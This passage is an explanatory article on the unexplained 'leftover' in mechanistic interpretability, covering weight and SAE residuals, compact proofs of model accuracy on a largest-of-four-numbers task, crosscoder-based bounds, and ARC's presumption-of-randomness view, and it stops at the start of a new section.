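# Unstructured noise in trained networks and the limits of complete explanation

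## What is left over when a network has been explained

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out how a trained neural network computes its outputs. Their explanations are almost always partial. A researcher finds a pattern in the network's numbers and shows that it produces some behaviour, but other numbers remain with no visible pattern. The *leftover* of an explanation is the part of the network's weights or activations that the explanation does not account for. It counts as *structureless noise* when nobody has found a pattern in it that would allow a shorter description or a tighter limit on its effects. Researchers disagree about whether such a leftover needs explaining at all.

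### The parts of a transformer

A neural network turns one list of numbers into another by passing it through a series of layers. A typical layer multiplies its input by a matrix and then applies a simple nonlinear function such as the ReLU, which replaces every negative number with zero. The entries of the matrices are the network's *weights*. They start random, and training changes them in many small steps to reduce the *loss*, a measure of how bad the network's predictions are. After training they stay fixed. The *activations* are the intermediate numbers the network computes for a particular input, so they differ from one input to the next.

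Most language models are transformers, which *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes in a way that suits reverse-engineering. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and an embedding matrix $W_E$ turns each token into a vector. This vector is the first term in the *residual stream*, a running sum at each token position. Every layer takes its input from the sum and adds its output back. At the end, an unembedding matrix $W_U$ converts the sum into *logits*, one score for each possible next token.

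MLP layers process each position separately, while attention layers move information between positions through several heads that work in parallel. In each head, the QK circuit, which is the product $W_Q^T W_K$ of the query and key matrices, determines how much weight each earlier position receives. The OV circuit, which is the product $W_O W_V$ of the output and value matrices, determines what the head copies from those positions.

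Because layers affect one another only by adding to the residual stream, a one-layer transformer without MLP layers expands into a sum of paths from input token to logits, with one direct path, $W_U W_E$, and one path for each head. Multiplying matrices in the same way gives *virtual weights*, the effective connections between two parts of a network that interact only through the stream. This makes small models much easier to analyse, but it also means that a claim about behaviour usually depends on a product of several matrices, each of which the analyst may have described only approximately.

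*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) divides reverse-engineering into three steps: break the network into parts, form a hypothesis about what each part does, and test the hypothesis. The architecture's own components are poor choices for these parts because single neurons and attention heads often respond to several unrelated things, and some representations seem to extend over several layers. Researchers therefore look for directions in a weight matrix or in the space of activations. In both cases, they leave some directions undescribed.

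### A leftover in the weights

The standard way to find the main directions of a weight matrix is *singular value decomposition*, which factors any matrix as $W = USV^T$. The columns of $V$ are perpendicular directions in the input, the columns of $U$ are perpendicular directions in the output, and the diagonal of $S$ holds the *singular values*, the strengths with which the matrix stretches inputs along each direction. Keeping only the few largest singular values gives a *low-rank approximation*. Everything else is the remainder. A two-by-two case shows the split:

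$$\begin{pmatrix}3&2\\2&3\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}2.5&2.5\\2.5&2.5\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0.5&-0.5\\-0.5&0.5\end{pmatrix}$$

The singular values here are 5 and 1. The first matrix on the right corresponds to the 5, and it returns two and a half times the sum of the two inputs as both outputs. The second corresponds to the 1, and its output depends only on the difference between the inputs. The squared entries sum to 26 for the original matrix and 25 for the approximation. So an analyst who says "this matrix adds its inputs" has captured about 96 per cent of it by that measure, and has left out the second matrix.

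### A leftover in the activations

A *feature* is a direction or pattern in the activations that represents something the network tracks, such as a text being in French. In the simplest view, an activation is a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature on the current input. Networks appear to track more features than they have dimensions, which is called *superposition*. As a result, the feature directions overlap, and a measurement along one also picks up a little of the others, an unwanted contribution called *interference*.

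In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) work through a case with two features and a single dimension. One feature adds 1 to the activation and the other subtracts 1. If only one is present, the sign of the activation shows which one it is. If both are present, they cancel, and the activation is the same as when neither is present. If each feature appears independently with probability $p$, this failure has probability $p^2$, which becomes negligible for rare features. Three features fit into a plane similarly, at angles of 120 degrees. When one of them has strength 1, a measurement along either of the others gives −0.5, which a ReLU turns into zero. But if all three have equal strength, they sum to zero.

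Nobody knows a trained network's features in advance. To estimate them, researchers often train a second network, a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), on the first network's activations. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, give its general form:

$$z=\sigma\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x-b_{\text{dec}})+b_{\text{enc}}\big),\qquad \hat{x}=W_{\text{dec}}\,z+b_{\text{dec}}$$

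Here $x$ is the activation, and $z$ is a much longer list of feature strengths, called latents, most of which are zero on any one input. The columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$ are the learned feature directions, and $\hat{x}$ is the reconstruction. Training rewards a close reconstruction. Most designs also penalise using many latents at once, while others fix how many can be active. The difference $x-\hat{x}$ is the *SAE error*, which Engels and colleagues also call dark matter.

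Suppose an activation is $(4,\ 3,\ 0.5)$, with feature A along the first axis at strength 4 and feature B along the second at strength 3. A tiny SAE has learned both directions, but its encoder subtracts 0.2 from each strength before applying a ReLU, to keep weak signals from switching a latent on. The SAE therefore gives strengths of 3.8 and 2.8 and reconstructs the activation as $(3.8,\ 2.8,\ 0)$, leaving an error of $(0.2,\ 0.2,\ 0.5)$. The squared length of the error is 0.33, about 1.3 per cent of the activation's 25.25. Researchers usually compute the ratio over many activations, dividing the average squared error by the total variance, and call it the *fraction of variance unexplained*. The two errors of 0.2 come from the SAE, which understates the strengths of A and B. The 0.5 could be a third feature that the SAE has not learned, or noise in the network, and one activation is not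 enough to tell which.

### Where leftovers come from

Part of what remains unexplained may be left over from the random initial weights or from accidents during training. Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2022), in *Boundary between noise and information applied to filtering neural network weight matrices*, modelled the trained weights of image classifiers as a low-rank part that holds the information plus a noisy bulk. The smaller singular values followed the predictions for random matrices, and setting them to zero did not reduce accuracy. But when they trained networks on wrongly labelled images, the memorised errors were stored mainly in the intermediate singular values. In one layer of a small network trained on entirely random labels, training accuracy fell sharply once they had removed more than 30 per cent of the singular values, compared with about 90 per cent for a network trained on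 correct labels. Some of the directions associated with intermediate singular values looked random but still affected the output.

Researchers still use the additive picture, but more cautiously. *Pruning Deep Neural Networks via the Marchenko–Pastur Distribution* (2026) treats each weight matrix as the sum of an independent random part and a structured part, and presents this split as a modelling device, not a description of real trained networks.

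Interference is a different source of noise, because training produces it as a side effect of structure. When features overlap, some of the virtual weights between them serve no purpose. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, call these weights "essentially noise", although they do affect the output. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, found an example in a one-layer transformer. The largest virtual weight from the token "IN" to the logits raises the score of "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Whenever this weight changes the output, it makes the prediction worse. It exists because the model has to pass thousands of tokens through a residual stream of 256 dimensions.

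What is left over can also include features that the analyst has not found. In the synthetic tests that Shi and colleagues review, SAEs recover frequent features much better than rare ones. An SAE's sparse list of straight directions may also fit some structure poorly. Part of the activation may be dense, meaning that it draws on very many directions at once, or a feature may follow a curve, as one language model's running count of characters does. An SAE can cover the curve with many short straight pieces, but it will still miss a little between them.

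Finally, the explaining tool's own errors add to the leftover. A penalty on the size of the latents shrinks their strengths, as in the example above, and latents that never switch on waste part of the SAE's capacity. These errors provide little information about the network, and a better tool would produce a different leftover from the same activations. The leftover therefore depends on both the network and the explanation. Its size alone does not show how much each of the sources described here contributed.

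### What a complete explanation would require

Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, "even on arbitrary inputs", or to reach other practical goals. A *complete explanation*, in a stricter sense suited to asking what is left over, is an account that lets us derive the network's behaviour on a stated set of inputs, to within a stated error. Both the inputs and the error must be stated because an account can be exact on some inputs and only approximate on others. For the two-by-two matrix above, "it adds its inputs" is exactly right whenever the two inputs are equal, but over all inputs of length 1 it can be wrong by as much as 1, while the largest output has length 5. To be useful, the account must also be shorter than the network, since a printout of every weight would reproduce all of the behaviour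 without explaining it.

A small leftover can still be important. Suppose the next layer has to compute which of the two inputs was larger. The approximation returns the same number in both places, so all of the relevant information lies in the 4 per cent that the analyst left out. How important the leftover is depends on what the rest of the network does with it and on which behaviour the analyst cares about.

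In *Small Singular Values Matter* (2024), Staats, Thamm and Rosenow returned to their earlier question with language models and reached a different result. They sorted the singular values of each matrix in Pythia, an open language model, into ten groups by size and deleted one group at a time. In some MLP matrices, deleting the smallest tenth did more damage than deleting groups from the middle. In BERT, an older language model, deleting the smallest values before training the model on a new task had little effect on its final accuracy, but deleting them afterwards reduced accuracy sharply.

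Directions that are weak individually can also have a large effect together. Dewage, Pensky and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Outliers Reveal Dominant Learned Structure in Transformer Attention*, separated singular values that stand out above the range expected of a random matrix from the bulk below it. Removing the outliers from Mistral-7B brought it close to chance on three standard tests, so the large values clearly matter most there. In the value matrices of LLaMA-3-8B, however, removing 7,013 values from the bulk, about a fifth of all the singular values in those matrices, lowered the score on the multiple-choice exam MMLU from 0.66 to 0.25, which is chance level. The outliers in those matrices hold only 43 per cent of the total squared strength, and the bulk holds the rest.

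The gap can be just as wide for activations. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Gurnee and colleagues (2026) on the vectors a language model uses to represent concepts. One component of these vectors typically held 6 to 7 per cent of their variance. Swapping that component for another concept's put the new concept among the model's top five answers in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent for swapping the much larger remainder. The model is proprietary and Shi and colleagues found no replication, so the exact rates deserve caution.

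Size can mislead in the other direction too, as the weight from "IN" to "utions" shows. Turner and colleagues found helpful and harmful virtual weights at every magnitude. When they ranked the weights by measured effect on the output, they could delete the 70 per cent with the least effect and raise the loss by only about 0.01 nats (the natural-logarithm unit of loss), in a model whose training loss was about 3.3. Deleting weights by size did far worse. Most of that leftover was unimportant, but they had to measure effects to establish this.

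Researchers have proposed five ways of dealing with the part of a network that an explanation leaves out. The first is to use compact proofs to bound the damage it could do in the worst case. The second is to presume it is random, treating its parts as independent until someone points out a link between them, and to accept an estimate instead of a guarantee. The third is to look for structure in it, expecting better tools to reveal features and mechanisms in much of the apparent noise. The fourth is to remove it by training or pruning the network until little remains outside the explanation. The fifth is to ignore it, arguing that the purposes people want explanations for, such as detecting deception, don't require an account of every weight.

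## The view that the leftover must be bounded by proof

On this view, an analyst may leave part of a network undescribed only after proving a limit on the harm that part can do. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tried this on small transformers that pick the largest number from a list. They used their explanation of each network to prove a minimum accuracy for it, assuming the worst about everything the explanation left out. The proofs succeeded, but the shortest ones guaranteed far less accuracy than the networks actually had. A major obstacle was structureless noise, which does almost no harm in the actual networks but could do a great deal if its parts combined in the worst way.

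### The case for a guarantee

Jason Gross, the lead author, also works on software verification. In a 2025 interview with Filan, *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability*, he gave several reasons for wanting proofs. The most familiar is that testing can miss rare failures. If a model misbehaves on one input in a billion, a million random tests will miss the problem 999 times out of 1,000, whereas a proof about all inputs has to account for it.

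Filan pointed out that a guarantee of average accuracy would not help much here, since one bad input in a billion barely changes the average. Gross replied that his proofs divide the inputs into cases and bound the worst result in each. Researchers can therefore use the same method to give extra weight to dangerous cases, or to try to show that no input produces a certain output, though the bounds may then be much weaker.

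A strict guarantee can also cover more than the property it names. Gross's example is a web browser that never prints a document unless the user clicks the print button. An attacker who could run arbitrary code through the browser could make it print, so a proof of this property also rules out every attack of that kind. Evidence that unwanted printing is very rare would not rule them out, because attackers search for the rare inputs that cause it.

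Gross also argues that interpretability researchers mostly study the structure that produces a behaviour and spend little effort showing that the leftover, meaning everything else in the network, doesn't disrupt it. He compares the task to explaining how a person grows. A full explanation would have to cover the body's growth processes and show that nothing in the body acts like a poison, including the kind that kills at tiny doses.

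He also wants a score that automated systems cannot game when they search for explanations. In a common test called causal scrubbing, researchers randomise the parts of a network that an explanation treats as irrelevant and check whether the network's behaviour stays the same. But the whole network passes perfectly when offered as an explanation of itself. Rewarding short explanations does not fully solve this. "It computes the maximum" is short and, for a perfect network, correct, but it leaves out how the network does it. A proof about particular weights has to connect the explanation to those weights, and the amount of work this takes measures how much the explanation helps.

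### What a compact proof contains

All the theorems in Gross and colleagues have the same form:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(l,t)\sim D}\big[f(l,M(t))\big]\ \ge\ b$$

Here $M$ is the network, $t$ is an input drawn from a distribution $D$ together with its correct answer $l$, and $f$ scores the output. In the experiments, $f$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and every possible input is equally likely. The theorem is then that the network's accuracy is at least $b$.

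Each proof consists of a program that reads the weights and returns the number $b$, and a mathematical argument that $b$ never exceeds the true accuracy, whatever the weights are. The argument is short and holds for every network of the same architecture. Almost all of the proof's length comes from the record of running the program on one particular network, so the team measures length by the computation the program needs. This measure excludes the time people spend studying the network and finding the proof. The argument still has a technical gap, because it treats the weights as exact real numbers while computers round them. The team left the rounding error to future work.

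An analyst can prove a network's exact accuracy by running it on every input, which takes an enormous amount of computation, or do nothing and conclude only that accuracy is at least zero. Between these extremes, someone who understands nothing about the network can run it on half of the inputs, count the rest as failures, and guarantee about half of the accuracy. To be useful, an explanation has to allow a tighter bound for the same computation, or the same bound for less. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), which proposes criteria for judging interpretability research, therefore treats compact proofs as a test of both accuracy and simplicity, because an accurate explanation allows a tight bound and a simple one allows a proof that takes little computation. The explanation itself can come from any other method.

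These proofs are demanding because of how they treat the leftover. Researchers often test whether part of a network matters by ablating it, which usually means setting it to zero or to its average value. Gross and colleagues instead set the unexplained parts to the values that hurt performance most, which they call *pessimal ablation*. The network is guaranteed to be at least as accurate as this worst case, since the real values cannot be worse.

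Suppose the explained part of a network puts the right answer 5 points ahead of every wrong one. If the analyst can prove that the leftover never changes this lead by more than 3, the network must be right. If the best bound the analyst can prove is 6, the input counts as a failure, even if the actual change is only 0.1. The guarantee therefore depends on what the analyst can prove with little computation, as well as on what the leftover does.

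### Picking the largest of four numbers

The networks have a single attention layer with one head, no MLP layer and a residual stream of width 32. They read four whole numbers between 0 and 63 and must output the largest. There are $64^4$ possible inputs, about 16.8 million, which is few enough to test the networks on all of them and compare every guarantee with actual performance. The team trained 151 networks from different random starting points, each on less than 2.5 per cent of the possible inputs. Their average accuracy was 99.92 per cent.

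All the models work in much the same way. The head attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. A number's attention score rises by about 1.24 on average for each increase of one. The softmax function exponentiates these scores and converts them into shares of attention, so each number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as the number just below it. The OV circuit then raises the logit of the number that received the attention. It does this reliably for numbers above about 6, and very few random lists have a maximum smaller than that.

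Everything else appears to be noise. For example, the attention scores also depend slightly on a number's position in the list. When the team set this dependence to zero, average accuracy went from 0.9992 to 0.9993. In an ordinary ablation study, researchers would stop there and conclude that the component is unimportant. A proof must also show that the component's actual values cannot change an answer.

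### What the proofs guarantee

The team wrote 102 proof strategies. Four of them show the range, with $v$ for the number of possible tokens (64), $k$ for the length of the list (4) and $d$ for the width of the network (32):

| Proof | How the cost grows | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy, average of 151 networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | $v^{k+1}kd$ | $2^{47}$ | 0.999 |
| Cubic | $v^3k^2$ | $2^{25}$ | 0.953 |
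| Sub-cubic | $v^2k^2+v^2d$ | $2^{21}$ | 0.702 |
| Most compact | $v^2k^2+vd+v^2d$ | $2^{21}$ | 0.283 |

The cubic proof requires little understanding of the network beyond the fact that it gets its answer by attending to one token, as Gross explained to Filan. The head's output is a weighted average of what it would copy from each position, so if several numbers each leave the answer correct on their own, mixing them in one list will too. In the list 3, 9, 20, 5, the largest number is 20 and the last number, which determines the attention scores, is 5. If the network is right on every list built from 20, 5 and 3, and on every list built from 20, 5 and 9, it must also be right on the original list. The program therefore has to check only combinations of three numbers, assuming the worst-case order for each.

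This cuts the computation by a factor of about four million and lowers the guaranteed accuracy by less than five percentage points. The advantage is larger for longer lists. For lists of 20 numbers, Gross and colleagues estimate that brute force would take $2^{148}$ operations, around $2^{70}$ times the computation used to train GPT-3. Their cubic proof guarantees 88 per cent accuracy on such lists and runs in under two minutes.

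To run in less than cubic time, the program cannot check every combination of three numbers. The sub-cubic proof relies on attention depending mainly on the size of the numbers. It groups all numbers that are at least a certain gap below the maximum, and assumes that the head copies the most harmful contribution any of them could make. It counts lists with another number inside the gap as failures. In the network the team studied most closely, the gaps were usually between 1 and 5, and about 6.9 per cent of lists had another number inside them.

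Worst cases that an analyst works out separately can contradict one another. Suppose one quantity is 10 when $y=1$ and 0 when $y=2$, while a second is −10 when $y=1$ and 0 when $y=2$. Their sum is always 0. But the smallest value of the first is 0 and the smallest value of the second is −10, so minimising them separately guarantees only −10, a total that would require $y$ to be 1 and 2 at once. The team's *mean+diff trick* reduces this kind of loss. For a quantity $f$ that depends on $x$ and $y$, and a quantity $g$ that depends on $y$ and $z$, it uses

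$$\min_{x,y,z}\,(f_{xy}+g_{yz})\ \ge\ \min_{y,z}\,(\bar f_y+g_{yz})+\min_{x,y}\,(f_{xy}-\bar f_y)$$

where $\bar f_y$ is the average of $f$ over $x$. Moving the average into the second quantity lets the large parts cancel before any minimising happens. The only loss comes from how much $f$ varies with $x$, which is small in these networks. Without the trick, the sub-cubic guarantee falls from 0.702 to 0.349. Half of it had depended on keeping track of a variable that two terms share.

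The most compact proof also uses low-rank approximations of two matrices, the attention scores and the direct path from the last number to the logits. It bounds the errors without multiplying the matrices out. The team found no way to reduce the computation for the OV circuit, which still scales as $v^2d$, so the total number of operations hardly falls for such a small network. The guarantee drops to 0.283. Most of the loss comes from the attention scores, since the guarantee is still only 0.316 when the program computes the direct path in full.

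A low guarantee does not by itself show that an explanation is poor. Among proofs of the same kind, networks whose attention matrix is closer to the simple pattern in the explanation tend to get better guarantees. But across different kinds of proof, those that use the most understanding of the network give the weakest guarantees, because they compress its computation more and lose more in doing so. A fair comparison is therefore between explanations that lead to proofs of similar length.

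### Bounding the noise in the attention scores

The attention scores form a table with a row for each possible last number and a column for each number the head might attend to. This table is the product of four matrices,

$$E_q\,Q\,K^T\bar E^T,$$

where $E_q$ and $\bar E$ hold the embeddings of the numbers and $Q$ and $K$ are the query and key matrices. In the network that Gross and colleagues examined most closely, the product has a largest singular value of about 7,440 and a second one just under 15. The rule "larger numbers get more attention" describes the first direction almost completely.

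To use this rule in a proof without multiplying everything out, the team separated out the main directions of each factor, two from each embedding matrix and one each from $Q$ and $K$, and computed their contributions exactly. The remaining error term is the product of four leftover matrices. The entries of these matrices look much like random draws from a normal distribution, although a test with random replacements suggested that their product is not entirely random.

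Only differences within a row of the error term matter, because adding the same amount to every score in a row leaves the shares of attention unchanged. So the proof needs a limit on how far the error can raise one number's score relative to another's. The largest such difference is just under 1.85. Calculating it requires multiplying the matrices, which takes on the order of $v^2d$ operations, so the team looked for limits that require less computation.

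One way to limit the error is to use the largest singular value, which is the most that a matrix can stretch any vector. The difference between two entries in a row comes from applying the matrix to a vector with one entry of 1, one of −1 and zeros elsewhere. This vector has length $\sqrt2$, so the difference is at most $\sqrt2$ times the largest singular value. That value is about 7.6 for the whole error term, which gives a limit of 10.7. Another way is to multiply the largest singular values of the four leftover matrices, which are about 4, 1.4, 1.4 and 4. Their product is about 30, which gives a limit of 43. This limit is looser because it allows for the direction each matrix stretches most always feeding into the direction the next one stretches most.

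Both calculations take on the order of $vd^2$ operations. The Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries, is faster to compute because it takes a single pass over the entries. It is never smaller than the largest singular value, so it gives a valid limit. But it combines the strength of all directions, and many directions in a noisy matrix have similar strength, so it can be much larger than that value. The norms of the four leftover matrices multiply to 1,932, and the limit is 2,732.

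The team did better with an inequality designed for differences within a row, which they call the *max row-diff trick*. For any two matrices $A$ and $B$,

$$\max_{r,i,j}\big((AB)_{ri}-(AB)_{rj}\big)\ \le\ \max_r\sum_k |A_{rk}|\,\max_{i,j}\,(B_{ki}-B_{kj})$$

Each row of $AB$ is a weighted sum of the rows of $B$. The right-hand side is the sum of the largest differences within each row of $B$, each multiplied by the size of its weight. It loses accuracy because each row of $B$ may have its largest difference in a different place. If $A$ is the single row $(1,\ 1)$ and $B$ has rows $(1,\ 0)$ and $(0,\ 1)$, then $AB$ is $(1,\ 1)$. Its entries are equal, but the inequality still allows a difference of 2.

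When the team multiplied out some of the leftover matrices and applied the inequality to the resulting pair, they got a limit of 7.94. When they first removed two main directions from all four matrices, the limit fell to 5.67, again with about $vd^2$ operations. Applying the inequality repeatedly along the whole chain uses each matrix entry only once, so the number of operations is linear in the number of parameters. That is about the least any proof that reads the weights could need, but the limit rises to 97.

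The network divides its attention scores by $\sqrt{32}$, about 5.66, before it applies the softmax. After the same division, the limits are comparable with the step of 1.24 between neighbouring numbers. The last column below shows how far the largest number must be above another before it is certain to receive more attention, if every step is worth 1.24:

| Method | Cost | Limit | Divided by $\sqrt{32}$ | Lead needed |
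|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplying everything out | $v^2d$ | 1.85 | 0.33 | 1 |
| Best row-difference bound | $vd^2$ | 5.67 | 1.00 | 1 |
| Singular value of the product | $vd^2$ | 10.7 | 1.89 | 2 |
| Singular values of the four factors | $vd^2$ | 43 | 7.6 | 7 |
| Row-difference bound, linear in parameters | $vd$ | 97 | 17.2 | 14 |
| Frobenius norms of the four factors | $vd$ | 2,732 | 483 | about 390 |

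The bound from the Frobenius norms is useless, since the numbers only go up to 63. A lead of 14 is possible, but the largest number is that far above every smaller number in only about 40 per cent of lists. Even in those lists, receiving slightly more attention than the others does not guarantee a correct answer. When the direct path is treated with a method that takes little compute, the row-difference proof guarantees 64 per cent accuracy for this network. The proof that is linear in the number of parameters takes less compute than the row-difference proof but guarantees only 29 per cent.

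The noise is the same in every row of the table, but the analyst repeats a different amount of the computation in each. The usable limit that takes the least computation is 52 times the true value because it leaves out nearly all of the cancellation between positive and negative terms.

Gross and colleagues treat such a gap as a sign of missing understanding. They can explain why the limit of 5.67 works: once the main directions are removed, any two numbers have similar overlaps with any given direction in the residual stream. They have no comparable account of how the remaining factors combine, and this is where the proof that takes less computation fails. But they also suspect that in many cases there is no short, human-readable reason why errors stay small. If they are right, the view faces a serious difficulty, because some leftovers may be harmless by coincidence, and further study would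 not produce a short proof that they are.

### Why not multiply the matrices?

Filan objected that multiplying a few matrices takes little compute compared with running a network on every input, so the proof could compute the exact answer. Gross agreed that the multiplication doesn't take too much compute, even in a large network with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, but said this approach stops working once there are nonlinearities between the matrices.

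Two matrices applied in sequence can be multiplied into one matrix that gives their output for every input. If there is a ReLU between them, each hidden unit is either active or set to zero depending on the input, and each pattern of active units has its own combined matrix. Ten units allow up to 1,024 patterns, and 100 units allow up to about $10^{30}$. The analyst could consider only the patterns that actual inputs produce, but finding them by running the network on those inputs is again a brute-force method.

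This is a good answer for networks in general, but it doesn't apply to the networks in the experiment, which have no MLP layers. For those networks, the exact calculation takes only about twice as much compute as the methods that scale as $vd^2$. The attention example shows clearly how worst-case bounds become loose, but evidence that researchers have no alternative to loose bounds has to come from networks with nonlinear layers.

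Filan also asked why not compute a random sample of the entries in the product and infer statistically that the rest are small. Gross liked the idea and was looking for someone to work on it. He had started with proofs because the theory behind them is more settled and they don't require assumptions about independence. A sample also gives weaker assurance than a proof, since 50 random checks in a table of 4,096 entries would miss a single dangerous entry about 99 per cent of the time.

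### Proofs for networks with nonlinear layers

*Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024), by Yip, Agrawal, Chan and Gross, examines a ReLU layer in networks that add two numbers and give the remainder after division by a fixed number, as a clock does with hours. Nanda and colleagues had described the other parts of such a network in 2023 but treated the ReLU layer as a black box. Zhong and colleagues then described a similar layer by running it on every input, which amounts to a complete list of what the layer does, with no compression.

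The new explanation is that the layer approximates an integral. The network represents each number as a position on a circle. Each neuron supplies the area of one box under a curve that repeats around the circle, and the boxes together approximate the total area. Shifting the starting point on the circle does not change that area, so an argument about one possible answer applies to all the others. Gross told Filan that the main thing left to prove is that the approximate integral is positive. The computation needed for the proof then scales roughly with the number of parameters in this part of the network plus the number of inputs, rather than with their product, as it does for brute force.

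The resulting bounds were still loose, and Gross called them "kind of bad". The boxes overestimate the area in some places and underestimate it in others. If two boxes are wrong by +0.3 and −0.3, the total is right, but a proof that doesn't account for this cancellation has to allow for a total error of up to 0.6. The team knows where the network places its boxes, but not why the errors cancel as well as they do. The same problem arose with the attention scores, and it remains even though this explanation is much better.

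Wu, Jaburi, Drori and Gross obtained the most encouraging result in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024), later renamed *Unifying and Verifying Mechanistic Interpretations*. They studied networks trained to combine two elements of a group, which is a set of elements with a rule for combining them. For example, the ways of shuffling a pack of cards form a group, in which one shuffle followed by another is equivalent to a single shuffle. Earlier researchers had claimed to understand these networks, but Wu and colleagues found that they had missed much of the internal structure. Proofs based on the new explanation gave useful bounds for a large fraction of the networks.

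The failures were also informative, because many of the networks for which the team could not obtain a bound turned out not to follow the proposed explanation. A proof attempt can therefore expose a wrong explanation, which is a large part of what supporters want from it. However, a proof can also fail on a network that does follow the explanation if its noise is too hard to bound.

In each of these proofs, the analyst writes down an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly, then calculates how far the real network could depart from it and still give the right answer. This takes very little computation. Showing that the real network stays within that margin takes as much computation as several runs of the network. When Filan asked how much of a proof deals with error terms, which bound the leftover, Gross answered, "Essentially all of it." He also reported that the error-bounding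 tricks from the largest-number task carried over unchanged to both later projects.

### Attempts on language models

People wrote all of these proofs by hand, one task at a time. A more recent project tries to produce them from crosscoders, which are sparse autoencoders that reconstruct the activations of many layers from a single list of features. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes how such a list could lead to a proof about any model.

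The argument goes through the model layer by layer. Let $a^l$ be the true activation at layer $l$, $u$ the list of feature strengths, and $W^l_{\text{dec}}u$ the crosscoder's reconstruction. If the error at the previous layer is at most $\varepsilon^{l-1}$, then

$$\|a^l-W^l_{\text{dec}}u\|\ \le\ K^l\varepsilon^{l-1}+\|f^l(W^{l-1}_{\text{dec}}u)-W^l_{\text{dec}}u\|$$

where $f^l$ is the function that layer $l$ computes and $K^l$ is the most by which it can magnify a difference between two inputs. The first term is the earlier error after passing through the layer. The second is new error, the distance between what the layer does to the reconstructed activation and what the crosscoder gives for the next layer.

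Calculating the new error for every piece of text would take as long as running the model, so the proof has to work feature by feature. This is difficult because an MLP neuron responds to the sum of all the features that reach it. The researchers assign each neuron its strongest feature on a given input and treat the other features' contributions as error. In a standard crosscoder for TinyStories-Instruct-33M, a small model that writes children's stories, the strongest feature supplied only 30 per cent of the total on average. The bounds were non-vacuous for a single MLP layer but vacuous for the whole model. Gross had told Filan in 2025 that he expected vacuous bounds for the whole model unless the crosscoder had nearly as many features as the dataset had examples.

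The researchers made the crosscoder easier to use in a proof by penalising interactions during its training. This raised the strongest feature's share from 30 to 60 per cent with almost no increase in reconstruction error. With a moderate penalty, they could delete all but the strongest feature at each neuron in a middle layer and keep 63 per cent of the performance that the full reconstruction recovered, compared with 10 per cent for a standard crosscoder. A stronger penalty raised the share to 80 per cent but halved the quality of the full reconstruction in that layer. *Interactions between crosscoder features* therefore presents its measure of interaction as the main result and the full proof as a plan.

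Interference makes the problem harder. Gross told Filan that developers might fine-tune a network to suppress noise that serves no purpose anywhere, but they cannot simply delete noise from circuits that are useful elsewhere. Random directions in a high-dimensional space are almost always nearly perpendicular, so features that share the space usually interfere very little with one another. But to prove this for a particular set of directions, an analyst has to compare every pair, which takes about 50 million comparisons for 10,000 features. Gross suggested replacing the random arrangement with a systematic one, whose overlaps would follow from a short calculation.

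In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) narrowed the goal and obtained guarantees on the error of SAEs on real language models. They considered one layer at a time and only inputs close to a given sentence, such as versions with some words replaced by synonyms. For each layer, they constructed a region containing the activations of these variants. They then bounded the largest error that the SAE makes in any coordinate anywhere in the region. An automated search for bad inputs gives a lower bound, and a verification program certifies an upper bound.

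At layer 1 of GPT-2, the certified limit was below 1, which is about as large as the changes the rewording made to the model's activations. The errors were larger in later layers, and Ladner and Althoff think they were too large to allow meaningful interpretation. In the largest-number task, the leftover was small and only the certified limit was large. In GPT-2, however, the search found inputs with large errors, so overestimation by the verification program cannot be the whole explanation for the large limits.

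They also retrained the SAE for layer 6 with the worst-case error in its training objective. This reduced the certified limit by about 90 per cent, and the SAE used 81 per cent fewer features on average. But they could prove for only two or three of a sentence's 20 strongest features that the feature would remain among the strongest after rewording. GPT-2 itself may be part of the cause, since it changed its prediction of the next word in 21 per cent of cases when a single word was replaced by a synonym. The verification programs also cannot yet follow a region of inputs through an entire model. The guarantees therefore limit the SAE's error near chosen sentences, but not the effect of that error on the model's final output.

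Gross does not expect compact proofs about today's unmodified large models. He expects only proofs close to brute force, with small savings from merging inputs that the model treats almost identically, such as two capitalisations of the same word. He told Filan that existing interpretability is "horrible" by the standard of proofs, although he thinks it does decently at discovering structure. He sees no fundamental obstacle to compact proofs for models that developers are willing to alter until they match an explanation, but he expects this to take a great deal of work and to make sense only where the stakes are very high.

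When people need guarantees about behaviour, Gross would usually prefer to have an AI system write ordinary software and to prove things about that software. Filan was unsure this would be enough. Nobody has managed to replace pilots or air traffic controllers with a verifiable program, and the most capable systems for such work may be hard to prove anything about. Gross accepted that proofs about complicated AI systems might sometimes be necessary. In those cases, he said, developers should first simplify the system, work out the principles it uses, and have an AI build a new version that follows the same principles and is easier to verify.

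## The view that the leftover can be presumed random

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that looks for ways to predict a network's behaviour from its weights, supported the work on compact proofs for the largest-number task. But ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* concludes that provable guarantees will not work for large networks, because a proof must assume the worst about even accidental interactions between their parts.

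ARC therefore proposes to presume that the leftover is random. The analyst describes the known structure, treats everything else as if its parts were unrelated, and computes a best guess, which may change if someone finds more structure. ARC calls this a *heuristic argument*. More recently it prefers the term *mechanistic estimate*, meaning an estimate of a network's average behaviour computed from its weights rather than by running it on sampled inputs.

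Mathematicians reason this way about the digits of π. They expect a tenth of the digits to be zeros because nothing suggests otherwise. A proof would have to rule out every hidden pattern that could make zeros more or less common. ARC regards most of the noise in a neural network as similar to these digits.

### The presumption of independence

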